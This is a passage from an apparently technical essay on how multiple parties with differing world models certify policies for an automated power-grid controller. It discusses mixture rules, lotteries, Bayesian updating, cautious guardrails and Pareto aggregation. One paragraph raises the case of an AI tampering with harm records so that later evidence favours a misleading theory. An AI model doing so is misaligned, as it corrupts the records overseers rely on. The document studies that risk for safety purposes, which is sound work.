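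The policy must also be translated into each party's model. A policy that switches to gas when the battery cells fall below −10 °C can't run in a model that has no cell temperatures. Someone must add those temperatures to party A's model, along with party A's beliefs about how they behave, and party A may have no such beliefs.

The parties can reduce this work by writing the specification and the policy in terms of quantities that every party's model must produce, such as the supply at each substation and the readings from each sensor. They can then test the translations by replaying records of past seasons and checking that every model identifies the same blackouts. This will catch crude errors, but not errors about events that have never happened. Catching the remaining errors depends on human review. Another participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's sketch warned that people are poor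 at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and with ten parties there could be ten such statements to review.

### When no policy passes

Dalrymple expected that if the hypotheses behind his sketch were false, this would become clear before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". If no policy qualifies, that is a flop of this kind, and the grid stays on its default policy.

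Suppose the gas turbines can't run at half load, so policy 3 is unavailable, and the parties can't run cold-chamber trials. Policies 1, 2 and 4 remain, and each fails under one party's model. It's easy to see that none of the three passes every model, but with millions of policies the parties would need a way to prove it. One proof is a set of weights on the parties' models for which every policy's average risk exceeds the threshold, since a policy that passed every model would also pass under that weighted average.

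*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* concludes that once the current options are proven to yield no policy acceptable to every party, the parties should stop searching them and design new ones, for example by adding mitigations or safer operating modes. This is probably the best response when there is time, because nobody has to accept a risk they consider too high. For the grid, it might mean adding a third battery bank or paying a factory to shut down in an emergency.

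The parties could raise the threshold to 1.3%, which would let policy 4 qualify. A puts that policy's risk at 0.5%, so only B would be accepting a risk above the original 1% limit by its own estimate. The parties might reasonably agree to this if the default policy is worse. But if they raise the limit whenever nothing passes, the rule becomes "choose the policy with the lowest worst-case risk", and the 1% figure no longer limits anything. They could prevent this by fixing an absolute ceiling before anyone knows the results.

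**A quorum of models.** The parties could require the policy to pass most of the models instead of all of them. With two parties, this either changes nothing or lets each party approve its favourite policy alone. With ten, a nine-out-of-ten rule stops one extreme model from blocking every policy. But a policy could then pass even if a blackout were certain under the tenth model, whereas an equal mixture with a 1% limit would cap the risk under that model at 10%. The parties could restore some protection by adding a looser limit that applies to every model, such as at most 1% risk in nine models and at most 5% in any.

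Parties could also agree on an **admission standard** that a model must meet before it counts. Suppose a third party, C, claims that each bank fails in 60% of all seasons, mild ones included, but the records show one failure in 50 mild seasons. The chance of so few failures under C's model is practically zero, so leaving it out seems fair. B's model would pass, because B attributes the failures to severe cold and the records include no severe seasons. An admission standard can therefore exclude models that the evidence contradicts, but it won't settle a dispute like A and B's. It is also easy to abuse if the parties write it after learning which model is blocking the policy they want.

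### Drawing lots between policies

The parties can also randomise. Suppose the controller picks a policy at random before the season, choosing policy 4 with probability 0.65 and policy 2 with probability 0.35. Under A's model the blackout risk is 0.65 × 0.5% + 0.35 × 1.8%, or 0.955%. Under B's it is 0.65 × 1.3% + 0.35 × 0.4%, or 0.985%. Both parties can accept this lottery, although A rejects policy 2 on its own and B rejects policy 4 on its own. Any probability for policy 4 between about 61.5% and 66.7% would work.

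Under the every-model rule, a lottery over policies can pass even if none of the policies passes alone, because a policy that A considers too risky can be offset by one that A considers very safe, and the same can happen for B. A lottery can't do this under the shared-model rule or the mixture rule, because each checks policies against a single model. Under a single model, the lottery's risk is an average of its policies' risks, so it can pass only if at least one of them passes.

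A lottery between two policies doesn't always work. Between policies 1 and 2, A would insist on policy 1 with a probability of at least 45%, and B would allow at most 17%, so no lottery passes both models. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some lottery over a finite list of policies passes every model if and only if, for every choice of weights, at least one policy on the list passes the weighted mixture of the models. Policies 2 and 4 meet this condition, but policies 1 and 2 both fail when A's weight is between about 42.9% and 75.8%.

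Brice and colleagues prove that if any policy meets a given standard in all n models, then some lottery over at most n deterministic policies does too. A and B therefore never need a lottery over more than two deterministic policies.

If the verifier has both parties' models, it can use linear programming, a standard method for satisfying several linear limits at once, to calculate a suitable lottery from the table of risks. But a party may want to keep its model private, or may not have one in a usable form. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives a method for this case that needs only accept-or-reject answers.

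The basic algorithm proposes a lottery to each party in turn. When a party rejects it, the algorithm works out which lotteries that party would accept. It mixes an option the party accepts with one it rejects, and searches for the probability at which the party's answer changes. Each question halves the remaining interval, so ten questions narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point. The algorithm then proposes a lottery that meets all the conditions found so far, and repeats until everyone accepts or no lottery is left.

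On the grid, the algorithm might begin by offering policy 4 with certainty, which A accepts and B rejects. Further questions show that B will accept policy 4 if it is used with a probability of at most two-thirds. The algorithm proposes two-thirds, and A accepts because the risk is 0.93%, so the algorithm never has to find A's own limit.

For n parties and m options, the number of questions is at most proportional to

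n² + n·m·log(1/ε),

where ε is the precision of the parties' values and thresholds. The second term is the cost of learning every party's limits, and the first is the cost of going back to the others after each new proposal. A randomised version samples small groups of parties and gives those who object a better chance of selection next time. On average, the number of parties whose limits it must learn is at most proportional to m³·log n. Ignoring constant factors, this saves work with three options only if there are well over a hundred parties.

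Any method that is always correct needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to n, since any party it didn't consult might have objected. If someone guesses a suitable lottery at the start, n questions are enough to confirm it. When no lottery exists, the algorithm can identify a group of at most m parties whose demands can't all be met, which at least shows where a new option is needed. Finding the lottery that the most parties would accept is NP-hard even with full information, so combining lotteries with a quorum loses much of this efficiency.

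### After the draw

One objection to a lottery is that it leaves one party with a policy it rejects. B faces a risk of 1.3% if the draw selects policy 4, and A faces 1.8% if it selects policy 2. Both accepted the lottery beforehand, but the loser may feel that the draw itself broke the safety limit.

The reply is that any risk can look worse once some of the uncertainty is gone. Suppose one winter in ten is hard, and a policy has a 10% risk of a blackout in a hard winter and none otherwise. Its overall risk is 1%, which meets the limit, and B could accept it in October knowing that a December forecast might raise the risk to 10%. The lottery draw is another such uncertain event, with known odds. The verifier can treat a lottery like any other candidate. A policy may already choose its actions at random, and Bovy and colleagues note that over a fixed period, any lottery over policies has an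 equivalent single policy that randomises as it goes.

This reply assumes that the parties care only about the overall probability of a blackout, as they should under expected-utility theory. It is less convincing if the limit protects a right, such as a town's right not to be knowingly exposed to more than a 1% risk. A forecast of a hard winter is bad luck, but someone chose to hold the draw and to act on its result. B could also ask for a new vote once the result is known, which it can't do with the weather. The parties would therefore need to commit to the result in advance and use a source of randomness that neither can influence.

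Drawing more often can weaken the objection. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives the example of an online service that sends 90% of its traffic to a high-performing but riskier AI model and 10% to a more robust one. With many small draws, everyone is exposed to nearly the same mixture, so no one loses a single decisive draw. The grid could use a weekly draw between policies 2 and 4 if switching is safe and the risk is spread evenly over the season. If nearly all the danger comes in one freezing week, that week's draw matters almost as much as a single draw for the whole winter.

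The specification should therefore state whether the 1% limit applies before the draw or to whichever policy is running. If it applies to the running policy, the lottery between policies 2 and 4 fails, and without policy 3 the qualifying set is still empty.

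## How does each rule respond to new evidence?

A and B chose their failure rates before the winter. Once the batteries are running, each bank that fails or survives fits one party's model better than the other's. Under the mixture rule, this evidence can change the weights and therefore the verdict. Under the other two rules, the verdict stays the same until someone revises or removes a model.

### Reweighting a mixture

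If each weight is the probability that a party's model is right, Bayes' rule gives the new weights. Multiply each weight by the probability that the party's model gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

new w_i = w_i·P_i(data) / (w_1·P_1(data) + … + w_n·P_n(data)).

Suppose the weights are 80/20, so policy 1 (batteries) passes with a risk of 0.83%. A battery bank of the same type then fails on a neighbouring grid. A's model gave that event a probability of 2% and B's gave it 20%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.056, gives new weights of about 29/71. A and B still estimate the risk of policy 1 at 0.04% and 4%, but the mixture's figure is now 2.87%. Policy 1 had been certified but no longer qualifies, and the qualifying set changes from policies 1,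 3 and 4 to policies 2 and 3.

A season without a failure shifts the weights less than a failure does. A bank-season is one bank running for one season. If the parties start at 50/50 and see ten bank-seasons without a failure, that record has a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, under A's model and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, under B's. The weights move to about 88/12 and the risk of policy 1 falls from 2.02% to 0.50%, so it qualifies. Each clean bank-season multiplies the odds in A's favour by only 1.225, while each failure divides them by ten. After the failure in the 80/20 case, policy 1 would need 11 clean bank-seasons to qualify again, or six winters on a grid with two banks.

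Evidence changes the weights only if the models make different predictions about it. B is worried about hard winters. If B expects a 2% failure rate in mild ones, as A does, a hundred clean mild seasons won't change the weights. The ten bank-seasons above therefore have to come from the kind of winter the parties disagree about. A and B should write down in advance what each expects in each kind of winter, or B could later dismiss any clean season as too mild to count.

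It is less clear how to update weights that aren't probabilities. If B got its 20% as a concession in a negotiation, there is no obvious reason to shrink that share when a battery works.

### Testing once or continuously

In the 80/20 case, policy 1 passes in October but would fail the same test after the neighbour's battery breaks. The rule therefore has to specify whether the test applies once or continuously. If it applies once, the operator can plan ahead but may end up running a policy that is at almost three times the agreed limit by the parties' own method. If it applies continuously, the operator needs a replacement policy ready. Under the 80/20 mixture, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the grid's two banks will fail in the first season, and one failure would disqualify the policy for the next season.

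A continuous test also has to specify the period its risk limit covers. Suppose one of the grid's own banks fails early in the season. A blackout now requires only one more failure, with a probability of 15% under the updated mixture and 2% even under A's model. If the 1% limit applies to the rest of the season, policy 1 breaks it by everyone's estimate, although A had allowed for such a failure from the start. Applying the limit to each day would be far too lax, because a 1% risk on each of 90 days adds up to a 60% chance of a blackout.

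A more sensible approach would be to use the updated weights for next season's test and write the response to a mid-season failure into the policy. For example, the policy could start a gas turbine as soon as one bank fails. The verifier can check that whole plan in October, just as it can check the policy that runs ten cold-chamber trials before choosing between batteries and gas.

Frequent retesting also gives a dangerous policy more chances to pass. Suppose B is right, the weights start at 50/50, and the verifier repeats the test after every bank-season. Six clean bank-seasons are enough for policy 1 to qualify, and the chance of six in a row is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The chance that it ever qualifies is at most 32%. This limit follows from Jean Ville's 1939 inequality. Policy 1 needs the odds in A's favour to grow by a factor of 3.125. If B is right, those odds stay the same on average, so the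 chance that they ever grow that much is at most 1/3.125, or 32%. Later failures would probably disqualify the policy again, but by then the grid might have relied on batteries for a winter or two.

### Models that change only by decision

If the shared model has a fixed failure rate of 2%, the risk of policy 1 stays at 0.04% however many banks fail. This stability has some value, because a single failure doesn't show that the model is wrong. Under A's model, the chance of at least one failure in ten bank-seasons is 18%. The chance of three or more is less than one in a thousand, and the parties could agree in advance that the model's keeper must reconsider the model after a record that unlikely.

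With such a trigger, the keeper knows when to revise the model but not what to put in it, so A and B may repeat their argument with more data. They could avoid this by assigning probabilities to several possible failure rates in the shared model and updating those probabilities as data arrive. If the only possible rates are 2% and 20%, the shared model is a mixture of A's and B's models.

The every-model rule can keep a discredited model in force indefinitely. Suppose the grid sees fifty clean bank-seasons, all in hard winters. A's model gave this record a probability of 36%, and B's gave it about one in 70,000. Unless B changes its model, that model's 4% estimate still blocks policy 1, and if B prefers gas for other reasons, it has little incentive to make the change. Likewise, if the batteries keep failing, A's model stays in force until A changes it.

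The every-model rule can prevent the parties from getting the evidence that would settle their disagreement. If every policy that used batteries failed under B's model, the batteries would never run, and nobody would learn how they behave in the cold. On the grid, policy 3 uses both gas and batteries and passes under both models, so running it would produce some data. Without such a policy, the parties would have to arrange a trial.

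### Testing only the models that remain plausible

A middle course is to test a policy against every party's model except those that the data have made implausible. Two parties could do this without weights by agreeing to drop a model once the observed data are at least 20 times as probable under the other. By Ville's inequality, the chance of dropping a correct model is then at most 1/20, however long they keep checking. Fifteen bank-seasons without a failure would eliminate B's model, and two failures within the first nine would eliminate A's.

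With more than two parties, it is less obvious what to compare each model with. Bengio and colleagues give every theory a starting probability, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious theory is the one in the set that gives the highest probability of harm for the action being considered.

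The guarantee depends on choosing α small enough. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its starting probability, and M_α the plausible set. If α < δ·P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | τ*, data) ≤ max over τ in M_α of P(harm | τ, data)

at every step and for every action. The proof again uses Ville's inequality, this time to show that the true theory is unlikely ever to leave the set.

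For A and B with equal starting weights and δ = 5%, α has to be below 2.5%. B's model then leaves the plausible set after 19 clean bank-seasons, and the bound on policy 1's risk drops from 4% to 0.04%. Bengio and colleagues' other bound, which divides the largest product by δ·P(τ*), would start at 80%. The bound from the plausible set is much more useful, but they warn that finding the set is much harder than estimating the theories' probabilities.

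The weights also matter again, because the condition on α involves the starting probability of the true theory. Nobody knows that probability, so the parties have to use the smallest starting probability of any model. With ten equally weighted parties and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.5%. If α is too large, the set can exclude most of the models. With a hundred equally probable models and α = 5%, it keeps only twenty, because the twenty-first has a probability of 1% and would need 5% of 21%, or 1.05%. Which twenty stay depends on how the verifier breaks ties.

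### What the guarantee assumes

Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is on the list, that it starts with a probability above zero, and that someone can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. Under these assumptions, the bound from the plausible set holds even if the observations depend on each other, as they will when two batteries go through the same winter.

They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. If all the theories on the list make different predictions, the true theory's probability tends to one. After some finite number of observations, the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated harm will be at least as high as the true risk. The result doesn't give that number, so a verifier can't use it to decide when a grid has enough data.

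If the true model is missing, more data may not help, because reweighting can only move weight among the models that the parties have supplied. For example, if a coin is fair but one theory says that it favours heads and the other says that it favours tails by the same amount, the theories' probabilities swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to zero and one. On the grid, this would happen if the batteries' true failure rate were about 8.1%, where the evidence favours neither A's model nor B's in the long run. If the true rate were 7%, the weights would settle on A's model, and the mixture would put the risk of policy 1 at 0.04% when it was really 0.49%.

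The data may also come from faulty records. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm. No observation can tell these theories apart while the records are accurate. If an AI tampers with the records, later data will favour the theory about records, even though it is the wrong one for safety. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a cautious guardrail could block the first act of tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm and is still in the plausible set.

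### The exploding-bandit experiment

The guardrails in the 2024 simulation by Bengio and colleagues had to trade reward against safety because of how the simulation was set up. Each action is described by ten features, each present or absent. The hidden formula determines which features count, and an action's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent picks actions partly at random, favoring those with high expected rewards.

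Each action's rewards vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The "bandit" explodes if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best action, so the best action has a 50% chance of causing an explosion each time the agent takes it. The chance is about 16% for an action whose average is one point lower, 2.3% at two points lower, and 0.1% at three. The agent uses the same rewards to learn which actions are dangerous and which have high average rewards.

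Bengio and colleagues also tested a guardrail that uses the formula with the largest product of probability and estimated harm. They note that the theorem behind this method doesn't apply in their experiment, because the agent's observations aren't independent and some formulas make identical predictions.

At a threshold of 10%, the benchmark allows actions two points below the best, and taking these at all 25 steps of an episode gives a 44% chance of an explosion. At 1%, the riskiest actions it allows are three points below the best, and the chance of an explosion over an episode is about 3%.

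The experiment also shows how demanding the guarantee is. Each formula starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so at δ = 5% the theorem requires α to be below about 0.005%. At values that low, the guardrail blocked almost every action. A larger α lets the agent do more, but its safety then depends on how the guardrail performs in tests instead of on the theorem. This trade-off would be milder for stakeholders with only a handful of models.

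### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will learn little. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by giving a cautious agent a mentor, which could be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent adds world models to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set covers more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the set. With β at 95% and equal starting weights, the agent would drop B's model after 15 clean bank-seasons. If a hundred models were equally probable, it would keep 96 of them.

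At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. The mentor's actions then produce evidence that the agent would have been too cautious to seek. On the grid, the current human operators could be the mentor.

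Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event in a suitable class, the designers can set β so that the agent probably never causes the event if it has never happened before. The designers don't have to specify the event. These results again assume that the true world model is on the agent's list, and the calculations are intractable in general. The agent also aims to maximize reward, so nothing in its design keeps the risk of a blackout below 1%.

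### Critch's theorem and influence over values

The parties may have different goals as well as different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two principals should give a machine that will act for both. He looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

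Let U_1 and U_2 be the principals' utilities. Suppose the machine has taken actions a and received observations o. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are non-negative starting weights w_1 and w_2, summing to one, such that the machine's choice at every step maximises

w_1·P_1(o | do(a))·E_1[U_1 | o, a] + w_2·P_2(o | do(a))·E_2[U_2 | o, a].

Here P_1(o | do(a)) is the probability principal 1's model assigns to the observations o if the machine takes actions a, and E_1[U_1 | o, a] is the utility principal 1 then expects from the machine's next choice and the rest of its policy. The machine evaluates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. As observations arrive, it gives more priority to the principal whose model predicted them better.

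In the proof, the machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum. Critch then treats the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss at the start, which determines whose world model is true and whose utility counts. The best policy for that single problem updates its probabilities for the coin toss by Bayes' rule, which is why the priority given to each party changes with the evidence.

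His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Splitting the cake evenly gives each 20. No robot that keeps the weights fixed after it sees the cake can give both of them an expected value of 27. Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet, which both expect to win only because their beliefs conflict.

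The theorem gives a reason to update weights that came from bargaining. If A and B both care only about avoiding a blackout, the formula amounts to minimising the risk of one under the reweighted mixture. Keeping the weights fixed would miss a possible improvement, even if nobody thinks of the starting weights as probabilities.

In the cold-chamber example, with equal starting weights and ten trials, the formula selects batteries if no trial fails, half and half if one fails, and gas if two or more fail. The overall blackout risk is about 0.20% under A's model and 0.92% under B's, both within the 1% limit. A's risk is about half what it is under the simpler plan, which switches to gas after a single failure. B's is slightly higher than the 0.79% under that plan, so different starting weights could favour a different policy.

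However, a Pareto-optimal policy isn't necessarily safe. If the parties can choose only among the four original policies and lotteries over them, all four policies are Pareto-optimal, including the two that one party considers most dangerous. Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem doesn't account for what each party would get if negotiations failed, and it assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from one another. Critch also leaves open how to get them to report their beliefs honestly.

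A more troubling consequence is that a party with a poor model loses influence over values as well as facts. Suppose that A also wants cheap power and B wants the hospital to have priority in a shortage. They start with equal weights, but after ten clean bank-seasons the controller gives 88% of the weight to A's concern for cheap power and 12% to B's concern for the hospital. It gives the hospital lower priority because of the batteries' record, which is not evidence of how much hospitals matter.

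The parties could avoid this by updating their weights on beliefs and keeping their weights on values fixed. They would give up the gains from betting, so in the cake example each person would expect 20 units instead of 27. That seems worthwhile for a safety decision, because a town shouldn't lose its say over how much danger it faces just because it hired poor forecasters.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the theorem. The agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction.

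In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 2's model gave those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%, so they shifted the odds towards principal 1 by a factor of about six. A party that claims certainty can lose all its influence through one event. In a slippery world, the agent's first move slipped, which principal 1 had said was impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

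Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing principal would notice it was losing, since it might then be tempted to end the arrangement. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in the world the losing principal believed in. In the world without slips, principal 2 would have expected a good result until the ninth frame, when its prospects fell sharply. In the slippery world, principal 1 would have known after the first move that the agent would never reach its goal.

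The experiment confirms that the agent settles the bet as the theorem predicts, but its principals were models with fixed beliefs and could not withdraw, as real parties often can. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that contracts which make such bets explicit could attract more parties, provided that the parties still honour the contracts once the bets are settled. On the grid, B would have to keep accepting the controller's decisions after losing most of its influence because of the batteries' record.

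## What changes when the parties also disagree about what counts as harm?

Until now A and B have shared one safety specification and disagreed only about how likely a blackout is. In practice they may also want to prevent different things. A town may fear a week without power while a factory fears a jump in its bills, and each may care mainly about what happens to itself. Each party i then has its own specification ψ_i and its own threshold t_i, and the parties could combine these with their models in two ways:

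- The *own-model test* checks each party's specification only under that party's model. The policy passes if ψ_i(π, m_i) ≤ t_i for every party i.
- The *full cross-check* checks each party's specification under every party's model. The policy passes if ψ_i(π, m_j) ≤ t_i for every i and every j.

If all the parties have the same specification and threshold, both tests are the same as the every-model rule. If they have separate specifications, the two tests can give opposite verdicts.

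### Safe for each party, certain to harm one

Suppose a storm will hit either A's town or B's, but not both. A's forecasters think there is a 0.5% chance that it will hit A's town, while B's forecasters think the chance is 99.5%. One proposed policy saves money by keeping no repair crews on standby, so the town that the storm hits will lose power for a week. Each party's specification allows at most a 1% chance of such an outage in its own town.

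A and B each put the risk to their own town at 0.5%, so the policy passes the own-model test, even though one of the towns is certain to lose power. The full cross-check rejects the policy because each party's model puts the risk to the other party's town at 99.5%.

This policy would fail under any single model of the storm. If a model gives S probability p, the risks to the two towns are p and 1 − p, so at least one is 50% or more. The shared-model rule would therefore reject the policy, and so would the mixture rule, whatever the weights. When the parties share a specification, a policy that passes under every party's model also passes under every mixture of those models. When their specifications differ, the own-model test no longer guarantees this, but the full cross-check still does, because the same proof works for each specification separately.

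With two parties, this can happen only if their probabilities for S differ by at least 98 percentage points. With more parties, ordinary optimism is enough. Suppose the storm will hit exactly one of ten towns, and each town gives itself a 1% chance of being hit and each of the others an 11% chance. The policy again passes the own-model test and is again certain to harm someone. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) describes motorists who make a similar mistake. They all know the average accident rate, but each expects the accidents to happen to other people and so doesn't wear a seat belt.

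The full cross-check would reject the ten-town policy because of the 11% figures. But it would pass a policy that is certain to cut power to one of a hundred towns, if everyone agrees that each town's chance of losing power is 1%. The cross-check limits each party's risk separately, so the chance that somebody is harmed can be as high as the sum of those limits. Parties who want to limit that chance need an additional, joint specification.

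The cross-check also takes more work. Ten parties need 100 checks instead of ten, and A's model must be able to represent everything B counts as harm. If B worries about a hospital that A's model leaves out, someone has to add it.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People who disagree about both facts and values may favour the same option because the two disagreements cancel out. Economists call this "spurious unanimity", a term from a 1997 paper by Philippe Mongin.

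*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so his expected value from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.10, and both prefer to fight. But fighting is worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above five-sixths, and they can't both have that. Whoever wins, their values add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call off the duel.

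The usual way to respect agreement is the Pareto condition, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem uses a version of this condition, that society must be indifferent between two gambles if everyone is. The theorem shows that if each person and society rank gambles with known probabilities by expected utility, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The indifference condition means that society's ranking can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. This dependence is linear because mixing two gambles mixes all the expected utilities, including society's, in the same proportions. The theorem offers a justification for utilitarianism, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

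Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) showed that the result no longer holds when people have their own probabilities. Mongin's version, as Brandl summarises it, assumes that society and all its members maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. Society must then copy one member's preferences to satisfy the Pareto condition, unless all members share the same beliefs or the same utilities.

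The storm example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that standby crews would cost each town 1 unit and that a week without power would cost a town 100. Each town expects to lose only 0.5 units without crews, so both prefer not to have them. But wherever the storm goes, the towns together lose 100 units without crews and 2 with them. If society weights the towns' losses equally, it will prefer crews, against both towns' wishes, whatever probability it gives S. Even if it adopted A's forecast, it would have to give A's losses about 99.5% of the weight to agree with the towns. Mongin's theorem covers a much wider range of options, and over that range only a weight of 100% is enough.

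Gilboa and colleagues blame the Pareto condition for this result. They worry that a government might otherwise cite the impossibility as an excuse for ignoring minorities. Their restricted condition applies only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds if and only if society's utility is a linear combination of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition doesn't cover options on which beliefs differ. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions one person could have all of them.

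This gives some support to a weighted mixture of models. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even when people agree about probabilities, the restricted condition can require society to adopt a shared preference that everyone would drop if they pooled their private information.

Suppose a grid has exactly one of three faults, and a policy causes a blackout only if it is fault 3. A has inspected the grid and ruled out fault 1, and gives fault 2 a probability of 99.5%. B has also inspected it and ruled out fault 2, and gives fault 1 a probability of 99.5%. Both put the blackout risk at 0.5%, so the policy passes the own-model test, the full cross-check and every weighted mixture. But the two inspections together rule out every fault except fault 3, so a blackout is certain. Logarithmic pooling would detect the problem, because it gives zero probability to any fault that either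 party has ruled out. A simpler precaution is for the parties to exchange their evidence before any test.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) treats combining values as an ethical problem that need not have the same solution as combining beliefs, or even use the same data. It cites weaker Pareto conditions that still lead to a sum of utilities but do not constrain society's beliefs. Parties who accept those conditions could first settle how to weigh their interests, then decide separately how to combine their models.

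### Standards between the two tests

The parties could require that their reasons for accepting a policy at least be compatible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a standard of this kind for trades. Everyone involved must prefer the trade according to their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it.

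In their example of a trade that fails, Ann and Bill bet on whether the price of oil will exceed $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds, and Bill puts it at one-third. No single probability makes both sides of the bet attractive. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts its chance of success at 90%, and an investor, Barry, puts it at 30%. Barry agrees to supply the $1 million in return for half the profit, which is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above about 17%. Agnes risks none of her own money, so she gains at any probability above zero. The deal passes because both would accept it at, say, 50%.

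A regulator can apply the no-betting standard without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people involved, their weighted total utility is higher with the trade in at least one possible state of the world. In the storm case, no such belief exists because, with equal weights, doing without crews leaves the two towns worse off in total wherever the storm goes.

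Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a stricter, belief-neutral criterion, which accepts or rejects an option only if the verdict is the same under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure of being right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100, or $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. A planner can therefore judge the bet wasteful without knowing what was in the pillow.

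The same reasoning counts against the cake-dividing robot in Critch's work on machines that serve two people. Giving one person the whole cake produces a total value of 30, whatever the cake's colour, while splitting it produces 40.

The belief-neutral criterion often fails to produce a verdict. In a variation on the pillow story, Bob thinks the filling is probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would benefit society by $100. The bet is worthwhile under Bob's beliefs but wasteful under Joe's, so the criterion classifies it as neither.

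The closest match to the full cross-check is the unanimity standard that Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*. It requires everyone involved to gain according to each person's beliefs. They defend it as a matter of good faith. If Ann believes that Bill is making a mistake by trading with her, her father might tell her to warn Bill instead of profiting from his error.

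### From trades to safety thresholds

All these standards depend on whether people prefer a deal to no deal, whereas a safety test compares a risk with a fixed limit. Replacing "prefers the deal" with "finds the risk to itself within its own threshold" can adapt them to safety. The next table applies the adapted standards to three ways of preparing for the storm. A single crew would be based near B's town. It would fail to prevent a week without power 3% of the time if the storm hit A's town and 0.8% of the time if the storm hit B's. Two crews would fail 0.5% of the time for either town. These numbers are assumptions, and A and B agree on them.

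| Policy | Risk to A's town (A's model / B's model) | Risk to B's town (A's model / B's model) | Own-model test | Passes under some mixture | Full cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crews | 0.5% / 99.5% | 99.5% / 0.5% | Pass | No | Fail |
| One crew | 0.015% / 3.0% | 0.8% / 0.004% | Pass | Yes | Fail |
| Two crews | 0.0025% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.0025% | Pass | Yes | Pass |

The one-crew policy passes under any mixture that gives A's model at least about 67% of the weight. It fails the cross-check because B thinks A's town faces a 3% risk.

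The table covers only mixtures of the parties' own models, but the no-betting standard allows any shared belief, which makes it a very weak safety test. If the storm could miss both towns, someone can propose a model that gives this outcome probability 1. Under that model neither town is at risk, so even the no-crews policy passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for trades, where a deal becomes acceptable if one adds a state of the world in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss". Nearly every dangerous policy has some course of events in which nothing goes wrong, so for safety thresholds the standard adds almost nothing to the own-model test.

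They don't limit the shared belief to mixtures of the parties' beliefs because, if some of the parties are wrong, all of them may be. This is a good reason to test more models than the parties supply, but a poor reason to approve a policy just because one outside model makes it look safe. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on Brunnermeier and colleagues' work and studies how a planner should choose a model when all the individuals' beliefs may be misspecified.

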